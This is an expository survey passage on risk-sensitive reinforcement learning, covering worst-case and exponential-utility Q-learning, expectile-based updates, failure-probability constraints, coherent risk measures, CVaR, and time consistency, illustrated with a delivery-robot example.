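One application is to a household that decides each quarter how much of an uncertain income to save. A household that distrusts its income forecast plans for a worse one and saves more. Using a model fitted to US data, Hansen and Sargent find that adding this distrust has the same effect on saving as raising the discount factor from 0.9971 to 0.9995. An economist could not tell from the household's spending alone whether it was pessimistic or patient, but could tell from the prices it would pay for risky assets.

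## The first risk-sensitive learning algorithms, 1994 to 2005

By the early 1990s, a designer with an accurate model could compute a risk-averse policy for many kinds of problem. But Howard and Matheson's recursion requires the probability of every transition, and H-infinity control requires the equations of motion. A delivery robot that has to learn its collision rate from experience has neither. Q-learning works without a model, but it learns expected returns, and changing the formula in its update is not enough to make it risk-sensitive.

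### Why the obvious estimate fails

The reward from a single trip is an unbiased estimate of the mean reward. It may be far off, but the errors cancel over many trips. The exponential certainty equivalent, $-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{-\theta X}]$, has a logarithm outside the expectation. If the robot puts the one reward it has just seen into this formula, it gets

$$-\frac{1}{\theta}\ln e^{-\theta X} = X.$$

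The logarithm cancels the exponential, so the average of these estimates over many trips is 4.9 for the fast route at every $\theta$, and the risk aversion is lost.

Collecting several trips before each update helps, but a large error can remain. At $\theta = 0.01$, the fast route's certainty equivalent is −87. If the robot estimates it from batches of 100 trips, about 37% of the batches contain no collision and give an estimate of 10, and the average over all batches is about −67. The average estimate is always too optimistic because the negative logarithm is convex.

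*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* describes two ways around the problem. A learner can store the expected exponential without taking its logarithm, so one sample is again an unbiased estimate. Or it can keep two running estimates, one updated quickly to track the expectation and one updated slowly using the expectation's logarithm. The earliest risk-sensitive learner used neither method, because its criterion contains no expectation.

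### Heger's worst-case Q-learning

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, complained that most researchers in the field had ignored the alternatives to expected value that decision theorists had proposed. Heger's own choice was the worst case. With rewards to maximize, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\big\{\, Q(s,a),\ \ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \,\big\}.$$

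The table keeps the worst value it has ever computed for each action, so it needs no learning rate.

Suppose the delivery robot chooses a route every morning with $\gamma = 0.9$, and the entries for both routes start at 100, the value of earning 10 forever. A safe trip on the fast route gives $10 + 90 = 100$, so its entry stays the same. A trip on the slow route gives $4 + 90 = 94$, which lowers its entry. A robot that follows the higher entry will therefore keep taking the fast route until it collides, so even the most pessimistic criterion does not protect it before the first accident.

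The collision lowers the fast route's entry to $-500 + 90 = -410$. Later safe trips cannot raise it, because the rule only takes minimums. The slow route's entry gradually falls to 40, its correct value, and the robot never chooses the fast route again. It would behave the same way if the collision rate were one in a million, if engineers had since repaired the fault that caused the crash, or if a sensor had reported −500 by mistake.

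The rule also needs optimistic initial values. If every entry started at zero, those for a route that always gives a reward of 4 and a route that always gives a reward of 1 would both stay at zero, so they would not show which route is better.

Littman and Szepesvári proved in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (1996) that Heger's method converges. The usual proof for Q-learning relies on shrinking learning rates to average out noise, but Heger's rule does no averaging. Littman and Szepesvári instead compare the table of learned values with a slower process that changes an entry only when the worst possible next state occurs. This process falls to the correct worst-case values. The learned values never exceed those of the slower process and, if they start optimistic, never fall below the correct values, so they converge to them too. The proof requires the worst outcome of every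 action to occur repeatedly during learning, so if that outcome is a car crash, the guarantee is useful only in a simulator.

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) report in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that Heger also introduced a milder criterion, which ignores bad outcomes whose probability is below a chosen level. This is essentially value-at-risk, which also ignores rare disasters.

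In 2003, Chris Gaskett tried another way to soften the method. *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Tosatto, 2018) gives his rule as ordinary Q-learning, except that the value of the next state mixes the values of the best and worst next actions. Tosatto notes that this does not truly optimize the worst case but works better in practice. The rule guards against bad actions later, but not against bad luck in the outcome of the current action. Both of the robot's routes lead back to the depot, so the mixture adds the same amount to each, and the fast route stays ahead by 0.9 however much weight the worst action gets.

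### Between the average and the worst case

As $\theta$ increases, exponential utility moves from the mean to the worst case. The fast route's certainty equivalent is 4.9 when $\theta$ is close to zero, −87 at 0.01, −454 at 0.1 and −495 at 1. *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Coraluppi and Marcus, 1998) shows that the exponential criterion always approaches the worst-case one in this way over a finite horizon. It also shows that the policies in between are not, in general, good compromises between average and worst-case performance.

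They propose stating the compromise directly. The controller maximizes the expected total reward subject to a limit on the worst possible total:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad G \ge b \ \text{ in every run that can occur under } \pi.$$

Suppose the robot makes ten trips, rewards are not discounted, and the operator can absorb a loss of at most 480 points. The best policy is to take the fast route until the first collision and the slow route after that. Its worst total is −464, when the collision comes on the first trip. Its mean total is 48.6, compared with 49 for always going fast, which could in principle lose 5,000 points. Always going slow earns 40. Exponential utility cannot produce the best policy at any $\theta$. Under exponential utility, the best choice does not depend on past rewards, so the robot goes fast on either all ten trips or none.

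This method requires a more complicated controller, which must track what has already happened. Coraluppi and Marcus also assume a known model, so their method is planning rather than learning. Like any worst-case criterion, the limit can fail if the list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

### Borkar's Q-learning for exponential utility

Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, avoided the sampling problem by going back to Howard and Matheson's multiplicative recursion, in which the logarithm appears only at the very end. The table holds positive numbers $q(s,a)$, and small ones are good. For rewards, the update is

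$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \eta\left[ \frac{e^{-\theta r}\, \min_{a'} q(s',a')}{q(s_0,a_0)} - q(s,a) \right],$$

where $(s_0,a_0)$ is a reference pair that the designer picks once and never changes. For a given table, the average of the fraction over possible next states is exactly the quantity the learner needs, so one transition gives an unbiased estimate.

Without the division, the entries would all grow or shrink together. Howard and Matheson's equation for the long-run factor $\lambda$ determines the entries only up to a common multiple. Dividing by the reference entry fixes that multiple and makes the reference entry converge to $\lambda$. *On the relative value iteration with a risk-sensitive criterion* (2019) compares the known-model version to power iteration, the standard way to find a matrix's largest eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and rescaling it.

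With the slow route as the reference pair and $\theta = 0.001$, the robot's entries converge to 0.9960 for the slow route and 0.9966 for the fast one. The robot takes the slow route, and its certainty equivalent per trip is $-1000 \ln 0.9960$, which is 4.

Borkar proved that the algorithm converges to the right solution with probability 1. The proof treats learning as a noisy version of a smooth motion. As the learning rate shrinks, the table changes so slowly that the noise from many updates averages out before the table has moved far. Its path then follows an ordinary differential equation,

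$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \frac{F(q)}{q(s_0,a_0)} - q,$$

where $F(q)$ is the expected value of $e^{-\theta r}\min_{a'} q(s',a')$ for each pair. It remains to show that the solutions of this equation all lead to the right table. This was most of the work, because $F$ does not pull every pair of tables closer together, as the discounted update of ordinary Q-learning does.

The estimates can be unbiased and still be imprecise. At $\theta = 0.01$, a safe trip contributes about 0.9 to the average and a collision about 148. At $\theta = 0.1$, a collision contributes about $5 \times 10^{21}$. The average then depends almost entirely on rare, enormous values, and a learner that has seen no collision has no information about them. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) states that the multiplicative form typically violates the assumptions behind temporal-difference learning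 and is inconvenient for Q-learning.

Borkar's algorithm also leaves out discounting. The step-by-step version of exponential utility, which Hansen and Sargent used to keep risk aversion constant under discounting, goes back to Evan Porteus in 1975:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{1}{\theta}\ln \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\!\Big(-\theta\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

This equation has a single solution, and each state has a fixed best action. But Coraluppi and Marcus point out that there may be no utility function for which the resulting policy maximizes the expected utility of the total reward.

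In 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* finally gave learning algorithms for Porteus's equation, with proofs that they converge. The algorithms use both remedies for the sampling problem. The paper also proves that the equation's value for a fixed policy is never higher than the policy's exponential certainty equivalent, so the learner maximizes a lower bound on what the operator wants to maximize.

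In its example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state with a reward of −10 at every step forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the risk-neutral values are 0.83 for taking the safe action once and 0.92 for taking the risky one. At $\theta \approx 0.11$, the values become 0 for the safe action and −47.6 for the risky one.

### Weighting good and bad surprises

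Neuneier and Mihatsch worked at Siemens and wanted a method for investment when they wrote *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (1998). They rejected the worst-case criterion because an investment manager following it would never invest. They rejected exponential utility partly because they believed that no model-free algorithm could learn with it. Borkar disproved this for undiscounted problems four years later.

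Instead of changing the rewards or the criterion, they changed how the learner reacts to surprises. With $\delta$ for the temporal-difference error, the new update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \times \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta > 0,\\ (1+\kappa)\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \le 0. \end{cases}$$

With $\kappa = 0$, this is ordinary Q-learning. With $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, outcomes worse than expected count for more than outcomes better than expected, which makes the learner risk-averse. Negative values make the learner risk-seeking.

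The entry settles where the weighted errors average to zero. For a single trip on the fast route, its value $q$ must satisfy

$$0.99\,(1-\kappa)(10-q) = 0.01\,(1+\kappa)(q+500), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = \frac{4.9 - 14.9\kappa}{1 - 0.98\kappa}.$$

At $\kappa = 0.5$, this gives −5. With a learning rate of 0.1, each safe trip then raises the entry by 0.75 and each collision lowers it by about 74, so the changes cancel out over 99 safe trips and one collision. The learner only has to bring the average change to zero, without taking the logarithm of an average. A single trip gives an unbiased estimate of that average change.

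Statisticians call such a balance point an expectile. It is like the mean, where the total deviations above and below are equal, except that the deviations are weighted before they are compared. In the usual notation, $\kappa$ corresponds to the expectile of level $(1-\kappa)/2$, so $\kappa = 0.5$ gives the 25% expectile.

An expectile is also an ordinary mean under altered probabilities. The weights multiply the odds of a disappointing outcome by $(1+\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$:

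| $\kappa$ | Factor on the odds of a collision | Collision rate the learner acts on | Learned value of the fast route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 4.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.9% | −5.0 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 16% | −72 |

The slow route is better once $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.08. As $\kappa$ approaches 1, the fast route's value approaches −500, the worst case.

This rule has several advantages over the older criteria. Unlike variance, it distinguishes good surprises from bad ones. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the route with a 1% chance of 509.8 is worth 1.5 and the fast route is worth −5, although both have the same mean and variance. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars leaves the policy unchanged, whereas $\theta$ would need adjusting. For the same reason, discounting does not make the learner less cautious about later stakes.

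Neuneier and Mihatsch state that for every $\kappa$ strictly between −1 and 1 there is exactly one solution, and that the look-up table version converges to it with probability 1 under the usual conditions. (The proofs followed in a longer article in 2002.) Convergence slows down as $\kappa$ approaches 1. With a known model and a step size $\eta$, each round of updates shrinks the error by a factor of at least

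$$1 - \eta\,(1-|\kappa|)(1-\gamma).$$

With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the contraction factor is 0.95 for a risk-neutral learner and 0.995 for a risk-averse learner with $\kappa = 0.9$, so the risk-averse learner may need about ten times as many rounds. A larger step size offsets some of this delay.

They also bound the cost of caution. The policy's mean return falls short of the best possible mean by at most

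$$\frac{2\kappa\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

times the gap between the best mean and the best worst case. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the factor is $18\kappa$, so the allowed loss exceeds the whole gap once $\kappa$ is above 0.06, and the bound tells a designer little about the values of $\kappa$ that matter.

The experiment used an artificial stock whose price moves between 1 and 2. The price tends to rise, but the higher it gets, the more likely it is to crash. At each step, the learner holds either stock or cash and pays a fee for moving from cash into stock. Neuneier and Mihatsch trained the learner on 2,000 data points, using different values of $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.3$, the learner became more reluctant to buy. At 0.8, it also became more cautious when it already owned the stock. At 0.9, it chose stock in only five of the possible situations, and the worst-case policy never bought any.

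They then simulated 10,000 runs for each of three policies, with $\kappa$ at 0, 0.2 and 0.4, from a starting point where a crash was likely. The cautious policies had fewer losses and about the same distribution of gains. This is encouraging, but caution sacrifices the least profit when a crash is likely. From a low price, where the stock usually rises, staying in cash means giving up gains. The market was also invented, and its rules did not change between training and testing.

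### Risk as the probability of failure

Geibel and Wysotzki thought all these methods were wrong to measure risk by the return. In a chemical plant that may explode, for example, the return is the plant's yield, and they considered it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the return when lives are at stake. They defined risk as the probability of ever entering an error state, such as a tank overflowing, and looked for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose risk is at most a chosen limit $\omega$.

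A learner can estimate this probability in the same way as a value, from a signal $c$ that equals 1 on failure and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps one table $Q$ for the return and another, $R$, for the risk:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\big],$$

$$R(s,a) \leftarrow R(s,a) + \eta\,\big[c + R(s',a^*) - R(s,a)\big].$$

Here $a^*$ is the action in the next state with the highest weighted score $\xi Q - R$. The weight $\xi$ starts at zero, so the learner first looks for the safest policy. If even this policy's risk exceeds the limit $\omega$, that is evidence that no policy can meet the limit. Otherwise the learner raises $\xi$ in small steps, learning again after each one, until the risk exceeds $\omega$.

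If the two tables use the same discount factor, choosing a weight $\xi$ has the same effect as subtracting a penalty of $1/\xi$ for each failure. The method therefore searches automatically for the right penalty, starting from an infinite one. If a collision counts as a failure with zero reward, the delivery robot switches to the fast route when $\xi$ reaches about 0.0017, which corresponds to the familiar penalty of 590.

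With a limit of 0.5%, the algorithm has to stop just before the switch and keep the slow route. The best policy here is to choose the route by tossing a coin each morning, but Geibel and Wysotzki consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, because they want predictable behavior.

The algorithm is a heuristic. For a fixed weight, Geibel and Wysotzki can guarantee convergence only if the return and the risk have the same discount factor. If only the return is discounted, the learner may switch back and forth between policies. Discounting the risk as well prevents this but makes distant failures look unlikely. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a failure that is certain to happen 20 steps away counts as a risk of only 12%.

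They first tried the method on a six-by-six grid with two goals and a row of error states along two edges. Each move went in an unintended direction with probability 0.21, and the risk limit was 13%. The safest policy had an average value of 0.442. The highest-value policy reached 0.46 but exceeded the risk limit in two squares. The algorithm stopped at $\xi = 0.64$ with a policy between these two, which stayed within the limit in every square where the safest policy did.

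In the main experiment, a controller sets the outflow from a tank that feeds a distillation column, which separates two liquids. The column works best if the outflow stays at 0.8, but the inflow is random, and its mean falls from 1.8 to 0.2 and then rises to 1.2 over the 16 time steps. The controller can choose among 21 outflows between 0.55 and 1.05. Its reward is minus the squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8, and it fails if the tank's level leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Pu Li and colleagues had solved the same problem in 2002 by mathematical optimization, using a known Gaussian model of the inflow.

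The table shows the total squared deviation from the ideal outflow (lower is better) for two required probabilities of staying within the limits. The figures for the learned controllers are averages over ten training runs, each tested 1,000 times.

| Controller | 80% required | 90% required |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, plan fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned plan fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |
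| Learned controller that sees the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |

The learned controller that observes the tank level did much better than the optimized plan, but it had more information. Of the two fixed plans, the learned one did better under the 80% requirement and worse under the stricter 90% requirement. The stronger argument for learning is that it doesn't need linear equations or Gaussian noise. Geibel and Wysotzki also ran a harder version, in which the concentrations of the two liquids had to stay within limits and the inflow had two typical compositions. The learner's lowest risk in this version was 6.2%, but they report no comparison with another method.

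They also tried Neuneier and Mihatsch's algorithm on the tank. Whatever the value of $\kappa$, it learned to keep the outflow at exactly 0.8. This policy never deviates from the ideal outflow, so its return is zero in every run, even if the tank overflows or runs low, and there are no low returns to avoid.

Geibel and Wysotzki conclude that methods based on the variability of the return are unsuited to the task. That is true of their version of the task, but its reward contained no information about failures. Neuneier and Mihatsch's learner might have done better if the reward had included a penalty for failure.

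### Later uses, and the trouble with kappa

Borkar's approach prompted the most further theoretical work. *A sensitivity formula for risk-sensitive cost and the actor-critic algorithm* (2001) had already introduced a companion method that adjusts the policy directly while a second component evaluates it. Both algorithms store a table with a separate number for every state or action. *A Learning Algorithm for Risk-Sensitive Cost* (2008) replaced the table with a weighted sum of features, and *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses exponential utility in deep reinforcement learning.

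Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule later found a use in psychology. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rule's two straight lines with a general increasing function $u$ of the temporal-difference error. The learned value of an uncertain reward $X$ is then the number $q$ for which $\mathbb{E}[u(X-q)]$ equals a chosen level. The exponential certainty equivalent is one such value, since it is the $q$ at which $e^{-\theta(X-q)}$ averages to 1.

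Shen and colleagues proved that their risk-sensitive version of Q-learning converges and fitted it to people's choices in a sequential investment task. It matched those choices significantly better than risk-neutral Q-learning did. The fitted functions agreed with prospect theory, in which people are often risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. The method therefore describes human behavior well, but an operator of dangerous machinery would not want a controller that takes risks to avoid a loss.

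The main objection to $\kappa$ is that it is hard to interpret. Geibel and Wysotzki note that its effect on the value function has no explicit formula. An operator can discuss with a regulator a 0.5% limit on the chance of a collision, but not a setting of $\kappa = 0.5$. For a single trip, one can at least read $\kappa = 0.5$ as tripling the odds of a bad outcome, which suits an operator who suspects that the true odds may be three times the estimate.

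This reading no longer holds over several steps, because the rule applies the factor again at every step. Suppose the fast route's 1% collision rate comes from a 10% chance of meeting ice halfway, followed by a 10% chance of sliding into something on the ice. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the learner acts as if each of these chances were 25%. It therefore acts on a collision rate of 6.25% instead of 2.9%, and the value of the route falls from −5 to about −22. The possible rewards and their probabilities are unchanged, and the robot makes no decision along the way. The only difference is that it now finds out about the ice before it finds out whether it will collide. Exponential utility without discounting gives the same value in both cases.

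## Risk measures from finance and the problem of time consistency, 1999 to 2014

Regulators require banks to hold capital against losses, so they need a measure of risk in units of money, which Neuneier and Mihatsch's abstract parameter $\kappa$ does not provide. In the 1990s the popular choice was value-at-risk, which ignores how large losses are beyond a chosen quantile. Researchers had usually started from a convenient formula and discovered its faults later. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) instead started with four properties that a measure of risk ought to have, then examined the rules that exchanges and regulators were using.

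A risk measure $\rho$ turns an uncertain cost into a single number. Outcomes in this section are costs to minimize, so the 5% CVaR of the robot's fast route is 92 instead of −92.

### Four axioms

For uncertain costs $C$ and $D$, the axioms are:

- *Monotonicity*: if $C \le D$ in every case, then $\rho(C) \le \rho(D)$. A drainage plan that never spills more than another cannot be the riskier one.
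- *Translation equivariance*: $\rho(C+a) = \rho(C) + a$ for any sure amount $a$. This is Howard's delta property. A toll on both of the robot's routes doesn't affect the choice between them.
- *Positive homogeneity*: $\rho(\beta C) = \beta\rho(C)$ for any $\beta \ge 0$. Measuring spills in liters instead of cubic meters doesn't change which plan is best.
- *Subadditivity*: $\rho(C+D) \le \rho(C) + \rho(D)$. If two districts each keep their flood risk within a limit, the risk for the whole city is at most the sum of the limits.

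Artzner and colleagues call a measure with all four properties coherent. They justify subadditivity by saying that a merger should not create extra risk. Wang and Chapman extend the idea to the components of a network or the stages of a process, as long as the parts don't work against each other.

Value-at-risk is not subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs. Suppose a trip on the fast route costs −10 with probability 0.99 and 500, for a collision, with probability 0.01. Its 5% VaR is −10, which adds up to −60 for six robots. If collisions are independent, the chance that at least one of the six robots collides is 5.9%, so the fleet's 5% VaR is 450. A manager who approved each robot separately would miss this risk. The 5% CVaR is 92 for one robot and about 465 for the fleet, which is below the sum of $6 \times 92 = 552$.

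Mean plus variance fails three of the axioms. Doubling a cost quadruples its variance, which breaks homogeneity. This also breaks subadditivity, because doubling a cost is the same as adding an identical one. The free lottery ticket that made the slow route look worse was a failure of monotonicity. Wang and Chapman give another example. A cost spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so with a weight of 4 on variance it scores 4/3. A guaranteed cost of 1.2 is worse in every case but scores only 1.2.

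Exponential utility fails more mildly. In Wang and Chapman's example, a cost is 1 with probability 0.2 and 2 with probability 0.8. At $\theta = 1$, doubling the cost raises its certainty equivalent to 3.81, which is more than twice the original certainty equivalent (3.73). Exponential utility therefore also violates subadditivity when two costs rise and fall together, as when two robots share a software fault.

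| Criterion | Monotone | Translation-equivariant | Homogeneous | Subadditive | Bellman equation on the original states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mean plus variance | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Exponential utility | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| VaR | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| CVaR | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Worst case | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

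It is hard to argue against monotonicity, but homogeneity and subadditivity are open to dispute. If a river can dilute a small spill but not one ten times larger, the larger spill is more than ten times as bad, and exponential utility can express this while CVaR cannot. Later theorists therefore defined a wider class, the convex risk measures, which need only satisfy

$$\rho\big(\lambda C + (1-\lambda) D\big) \le \lambda \rho(C) + (1-\lambda)\rho(D)$$

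for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, along with monotonicity and translation equivariance. Exponential utility belongs to this class.

Rau-Bredow, writing about bank mergers in 2019, rejects subadditivity altogether because a merger can raise the payouts of a deposit insurance scheme and spread losses between connected banks. But subadditivity compares the risk of the sum of two given costs with the sum of their separate risks, and connecting two systems can change the costs themselves. For example, if two robots share one computer, a single crash stops both. Subadditivity still holds for the new costs, but it doesn't determine whether connecting the robots was wise. The objection is a good reason not to use the axiom as an argument for mergers.

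Every coherent measure with finite values is also the highest expected cost over some set of probability models. For CVaR, the set contains every model that multiplies the original probability of each outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the maximum factor is 20, so an imaginary opponent choosing from this set can raise the robot's collision rate from 1% to 20%. The expected cost is then $0.2 \times 500 - 0.8 \times 10 = 92$, which is the CVaR. Unlike the opponent behind exponential utility, this one can depart from the model without penalty up to a fixed limit, but neither can give any probability to an event that the model rules out.

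### CVaR as a minimization

An axiom doesn't help a designer who cannot compute the measure that satisfies it. Averaging the worst 5% of costs seems to require finding the 5% quantile first, and that quantile moves whenever the decision changes. Minimizing a quantile is itself difficult, because it can have many local minima. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, removed the difficulty with a formula that now often serves as the definition of CVaR:

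$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{s}\Big\{\, s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - s,\, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

One can think of $s$ as money set aside in advance, with any cost above $s$ charged at $1/\alpha$ times the normal rate. Setting aside one more unit costs 1 and saves $1/\alpha$ whenever the cost exceeds $s$, so raising $s$ lowers the expected total until the chance of exceeding $s$ has fallen to $\alpha$. The best $s$ is therefore the VaR. For the fast route at $\alpha = 0.05$, $s = -10$ gives $-10 + 20 \times 0.01 \times 510 = 92$, while $s = 0$ gives 100 and $s = -20$ gives 282.

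The formula also makes subadditivity easy to prove. Adding the best $s$ for each of two costs gives a candidate $s$ for the combined cost. The combined cost exceeds this candidate by at most the sum of the two separate excesses, so the combined CVaR is at most the sum of the two CVaRs.

Suppose now that the cost depends on a decision $x$. Minimizing CVaR over $x$ becomes a joint minimization over $x$ and $s$, with no quantile to compute beforehand. If the cost is convex in $x$, so is the joint problem (provided the allowed decisions form a convex set), and any local minimum is the global one. With $q$ sampled scenarios in which the costs are $C_1(x), \dots, C_q(x)$, the problem is

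$$\min_{x,\,s,\,u}\ s + \frac{1}{\alpha q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} u_k \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_k \ge 0,\quad u_k \ge C_k(x) - s.$$

At the optimum, each $u_k$ equals the excess cost in scenario $k$. If the costs are linear in $x$, as they are for a portfolio, the problem is a linear program, and standard software can solve it with thousands of scenarios. The scenarios can come from any distribution, including a simulator's.

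Rockafellar and Uryasev tried the method on a mix of large-company stocks, small-company stocks and government bonds, with a required mean return of 1.1% a month. They modeled the returns as Gaussian to have a known answer to check against. With Gaussian losses and a binding requirement on the mean, the portfolio with the lowest variance also has the lowest VaR and CVaR. The choice of measure therefore matters only when the losses are not Gaussian or the requirement does not bind.

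Their proofs assumed a cost distribution without jumps, which excludes the robot's two-outcome trip and any finite list of scenarios. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended the theory to these cases and found that CVaR remains coherent there.

The same construction covers the older criterion, exponential utility. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz build their survey on the "optimized certainty equivalent", which replaces the penalty for costs above $s$ with a general function $\ell$ of $C - s$. With $\ell(t) = (e^{\theta t}-1)/\theta$, the minimum over $s$ is the exponential certainty equivalent. CVaR and exponential utility thus differ only in how steeply they penalize an overrun when there is a single decision, but they behave very differently over a sequence of decisions.

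### A plan that changes midway

Regulators wrote the early rules for a single period, with one portfolio and one loss at the end. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (2002) pointed out in *Coherent Multiperiod Risk Measurement* that having several periods raises new questions, because information arrives along the way.

Suppose one morning in ten is icy. On the other mornings, the robot's trip costs nothing. On an icy morning, the robot can wait for the ice to melt, which costs 50, or go, which costs 20 with probability 0.9 and 200 with probability 0.1. The operator uses CVaR at 10%.

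| When the operator applies the 10% CVaR | Wait if icy | Go if icy |
|---|---|---|
| The evening before | 50 | 38 |
| On an icy morning | 50 | 200 |

The evening before, the worst 10% of cases are exactly the icy mornings. CVaR averages the cost over all of them, which gives $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 200 = 38$ for going. This is lower than the average for waiting, so the best plan is to go. If the morning is icy and the operator applies the same criterion again, the worst 10% of the remaining cases are those in which going costs 200, so the best choice is to wait. The decision changes even though the original plan already allowed for ice.

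Time consistency excludes such reversals. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) defines it for two sequences of costs. If both have the same cost now, and the first is at most as risky as the second from the next step on, whatever happens in between, then the first must be at most as risky today. Waiting meets these conditions because it is equally good on a mild morning and better on an icy one, yet it has the higher CVaR the evening before.

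Static CVaR, which applies the measure once to the whole cost, has a related weakness. If the operator wasted 15 on every mild morning, the 10% CVaR of the plan to go would still be 38, because those mornings would still fall outside the worst 10% of cases. The operator therefore has no reason under this criterion to save money on nine mornings out of ten, which later caused trouble for learning algorithms.

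### Nested measures

One remedy is to apply the measure afresh at every step to the cost of that step plus the risk of everything after it. For costs $C_0, C_1, C_2$ at three successive times, the nested risk is

$$C_0 + \rho_0\big(C_1 + \rho_1(C_2)\big),$$

where $\rho_1$ uses the information available at time 1. Porteus had done this with exponential utility in 1975. In 2010, Andrzej Ruszczyński showed that the nested form is more than one option among many. Given monotonicity, a version of translation equivariance and a value of zero for zero costs, every time-consistent measure must have it.

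That result alone does not give a usable algorithm. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Computational Methods for Risk-Averse Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, describe two obstacles that the 2010 paper had to overcome. The risk at each step could depend on the entire history, and the theory assumed fixed probabilities, although in a Markov decision process they depend on the policy. Ruszczyński's solution was to let the measure depend on the past only through the present state, and to make the transition probabilities one of its inputs. The result is a Bellman equation with a risk measure in place of the mean:

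$$V_t(x) = \min_a \Big\{ c(x,a) + \rho_{x,a}\big(V_{t+1}(x')\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $x'$ is the next state, and $\rho_{x,a}$ measures risk under the transition probabilities for action $a$ in state $x$. The optimal policy does not depend on earlier costs. Ruszczyński also solved the infinite-horizon discounted problem, using versions of value iteration and policy iteration.

With nested CVaR, the robot's operator first works out what to do if the morning is icy, and finds that waiting is best, at a cost of 50. The evening before, there is a 10% chance of this cost, so the nested risk is also 50. The operator plans in the evening to wait if there is ice, and does so in the morning.

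### How nested and static risk differ

The nested measure gains consistency by measuring something else. Suppose that each of two independent steps costs 100 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The total is 200 with probability 0.01 and 100 with probability 0.18. The worst 10% of cases therefore consist of the 1% with a cost of 200 and another 9% with a cost of 100, so the static CVaR is

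$$\frac{0.01 \times 200 + 0.09 \times 100}{0.10} = 110.$$

In the nested version, the second step has a CVaR of 100 whatever happened in the first. Adding this to the first step's cost gives a total of 100 or 200, with a 10% chance of 200, so the nested CVaR is 200, even though only 1% of runs cost that much.

The gap arises because the imaginary opponent can change the probabilities more under nested CVaR. Under static CVaR, it can multiply the probability of any run by at most 10, so it raises the chance of a total loss of 200 from 1% to 10% and makes the total 100 in all other cases. Under nested CVaR, it can multiply probabilities by up to 10 at each step, and so by up to 100 over the two steps, which makes both losses certain. The difference grows with the horizon. Over ten such steps, the static CVaR is about 285 and the nested CVaR is 1,000, a total that occurs once in ten billion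 runs.

A designer can offset this by using a milder level at each step. An $\alpha$ of about 0.18 lowers the nested value for two steps to 110, and an $\alpha$ of about 0.35 lowers it for ten steps to 285. But the right correction depends on the number of steps and on the costs, so the designer still has to calculate the static risk to find it.

The nested value also depends on when information arrives, as Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule does. If the robot's 1% collision rate comes from a 10% chance of meeting ice and then a 10% chance of colliding on it, the static 5% CVaR of the fast route is still 92, but the nested CVaR is 500, the same as if a collision were certain. Updating the controller every second instead of every minute could cause the same kind of jump without any change in the machine.

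In an example from Çavuş and Ruszczyński, the nested value can be infinite. A process costs 1 per step and ends after each step with probability $p$. A repair that costs 1 per day and has a 50% chance of finishing each day costs 2 on average, and its static 10% CVaR is 5.25. With nested CVaR at any level up to 50%, the repair continues in all of the worst cases at each step, so its nested cost is that of a repair that never ends. At a level of 60%, the nested cost is 6. Discounting keeps the value finite, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a level of 50% or below, it is still 10, the discounted cost of an endless repair.

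### Carrying the running total

The other remedy keeps the static CVaR and gives the controller more information. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott worked it out for Markov decision processes in 2011, using Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. Since the policy and $s$ are both there to be minimized over, their order does not matter:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_s \Big\{ s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\min_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-s,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

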